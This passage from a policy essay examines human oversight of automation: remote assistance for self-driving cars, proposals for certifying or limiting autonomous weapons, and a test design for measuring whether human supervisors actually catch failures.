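Under remote assistance, a car that reaches an unclear set of cones might stop and send video to a remote worker, who interprets the scene and decides which side the car should pass. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the worker responds to individual requests instead of watching for a rare mistake. But the worker has to understand the scene quickly from a screen, and can get it wrong. In January 2024, a remote worker mistakenly cleared a Waymo car to go through a red light in San Francisco, and a moped rider who had the green light fell while trying to avoid it.

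The car must also detect when it needs human help. If it mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked one, it will drive on without requesting help, just as a Level 2 car does not warn the driver about an obstacle it has missed.

Demand for help can also surge. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help twice an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about 17 workers will be busy. If a problem affects the whole fleet and each car requests help 10 times as often, the company needs about 170 workers. A similar surge happened in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and a backlog of requests built up while cars blocked the road.

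Evidence for a remote service should therefore include how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, how often the answers are wrong and what the cars do if nobody replies. The first UN rules don't cover remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a list of future work. Britain has suggested possible requirements for how a car should behave when expected support doesn't arrive. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

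### Certifying the weapon before anyone launches it

Mary Cummings argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate about weapons should focus on "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People at the point of attack are often stressed, overloaded and short of time. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq had full control of their weapons when they mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

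Cummings wants two certificates. For the first, senior officials with legal advice would establish that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. For the second, manufacturers and armed forces would prove through rigorous testing that the weapon finds and hits such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, adapts to changes and resists hacking. Planners would be responsible for recognising the wider context, so the weapon would only have to recognise the target. Cummings thinks commanders would be obliged to prefer a weapon that met this standard. Cummings would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

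In Cummings's view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already qualifies for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, but moving targets are much harder. Cummings shows a vision system of the time mislabelling a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, as vehicles on a battlefield often are. Machine vision has since improved, so the example may be out of date. The larger problem is that Cummings knew of no established way to predict such errors in unforeseen conditions, so the second certificate depended on a test that nobody had yet devised.

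The first certificate can also be wrong. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse and reviewers had missed the error. The guided bomb worked properly, so a better weapon would not have prevented the deaths. Cummings points out that the line of accountability was at least clear, but that did not protect the people in the building.

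### Limiting targets, area, duration and circumstances

The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants people to judge before launch, but it would restrict what they may launch. Its reasoning, in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The user therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Nobody can do this unless the possibilities are few, so the ICRC proposes four kinds of limit:

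- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and missiles, and never people.
- It may operate only within a limited area and for a limited time.
- It may make only a limited number of attacks.
- It may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict, which would probably include those that keep learning after activation. It counts each target a weapon engages as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A commander who sent a weapon after 50 radars would therefore have to be satisfied beforehand that all 50 attacks were lawful. This closes much of the loophole that Roff and Moyes found in the word "attack".

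Suppose, for illustration, that civilian vehicles the weapon could mistake for targets appear at a rate of 0.002 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number is 0.002 × area × hours, so doubling both the area and the hours quadruples it. If the expected number is *x*, the chance of at least one appearing is 1 − e^(−*x*).

| Area | Time active | Chance that a mistakable vehicle appears |
|---|---|---|
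| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 1% |
| 10 km² | 5 hours | 10% |
| 100 km² | 5 hours | 63% |

The rate matters as much as the limits. It would be close to zero for a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over open sea, and far higher for one that attacks lorries near a town. A treaty that set the same maximum area for every weapon would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, which may be why the ICRC doesn't propose any numbers.

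The main objection, as with loitering weapons, is that the situation may change after launch, and the ICRC accepts that this could invalidate the user's judgment. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, that human involvement at earlier stages can't substitute for control at the point of use. They think human supervision is probably also needed in all but the most static and predictable settings.

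Even the strictest of these proposals, the ICRC's, still relies on a watchful human. It wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible, and wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself where they can't. Such supervision takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed for unmanned vehicles, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people, which removes much of the reason for automating them.

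Cummings hopes that a future weapon might detect a child in the last seconds and divert, which no distant operator could do in time. The ICRC's response to this kind of argument is that a technical safeguard doesn't by itself fulfil the user's duty to take precautions. The safeguard would be worth having on either view, but Cummings and the ICRC disagree about whether it could justify launching a weapon into a place where children might be.

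Limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates protect civilians only if armies observe them during a war. The history of landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons, suggests that such limits may not be enough. In 1996 states agreed to require fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. A year later, most states decided that these rules were inadequate and banned anti-personnel mines.

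### Testing the person and the machine together

Regulators who still want a human supervisor could ask for proof that supervision works. Ben Green argued for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before going ahead.

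Green was writing about governments that use algorithms for decisions such as whom to release before trial, but the reasoning carries over. The person would still recognise the context, and the regulator would know how often they fail to. For a Level 2 car, a test might work like this:

1. The tester recruits ordinary buyers of various ages, who use the car on their own journeys for at least four weeks, since drivers in the field trials were still changing their habits over that time.
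2. Each person then drives on a closed road. They have agreed to possible surprises, but don't know what will happen or when.
3. After a long uneventful stretch, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a soft dummy car. The automation has been secretly set not to respond.
4. If the driver doesn't act in time, a hidden backup brakes, and the tester records a miss.

Each person should face only one hazard, because after the first they will expect another. Different groups should face different hazards, such as a red light the car ignores or a lane marking that leads it towards a barrier.

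The ceiling on misses should depend on the car. In the model used earlier, crashes equal dangerous events multiplied by the share that drivers miss. Suppose a regulator will accept one such crash per 5 million miles, or 0.2 per million. The last column shows how many people the tester would need, with none missing the hazard, to be 95% confident that the car meets the ceiling.

| Dangerous events per million miles | Highest acceptable share missed | People needed if nobody misses |
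|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 299 |
| 4 | 5% | 59 |
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 100% | None, as the car needs no supervisor |

Some people will miss, so a realistic test has to be larger. With 300 people and a ceiling of 5%, the car could pass with up to eight misses. If 28% of drivers crashed, as in Victor and colleagues' track experiments, the car would fail by a wide margin. Its maker would have to make dangerous events rarer, restrict where the system works or find a better way to involve the driver.

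The test shares the weaknesses of other track experiments. Its result also depends on the choice of hazards, so regulators should change them each year and keep them secret. The first column of the table is an estimate, which the maker would have to support with data from the road. But regulators would learn more from even a rough measurement than they do from a driving licence and a camera.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that the UN rules for self-driving cars check a little more of what the person does. Under the proposal, a car would count someone as ready to take over only if they can reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. This would check one person at one takeover but wouldn't measure how often people in general succeed.

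An army could test an air-defence crew in a similar way by simulating misidentifications late in a long, quiet exercise, then counting how many mistaken shots the crew stops and how many correct ones it blocks.
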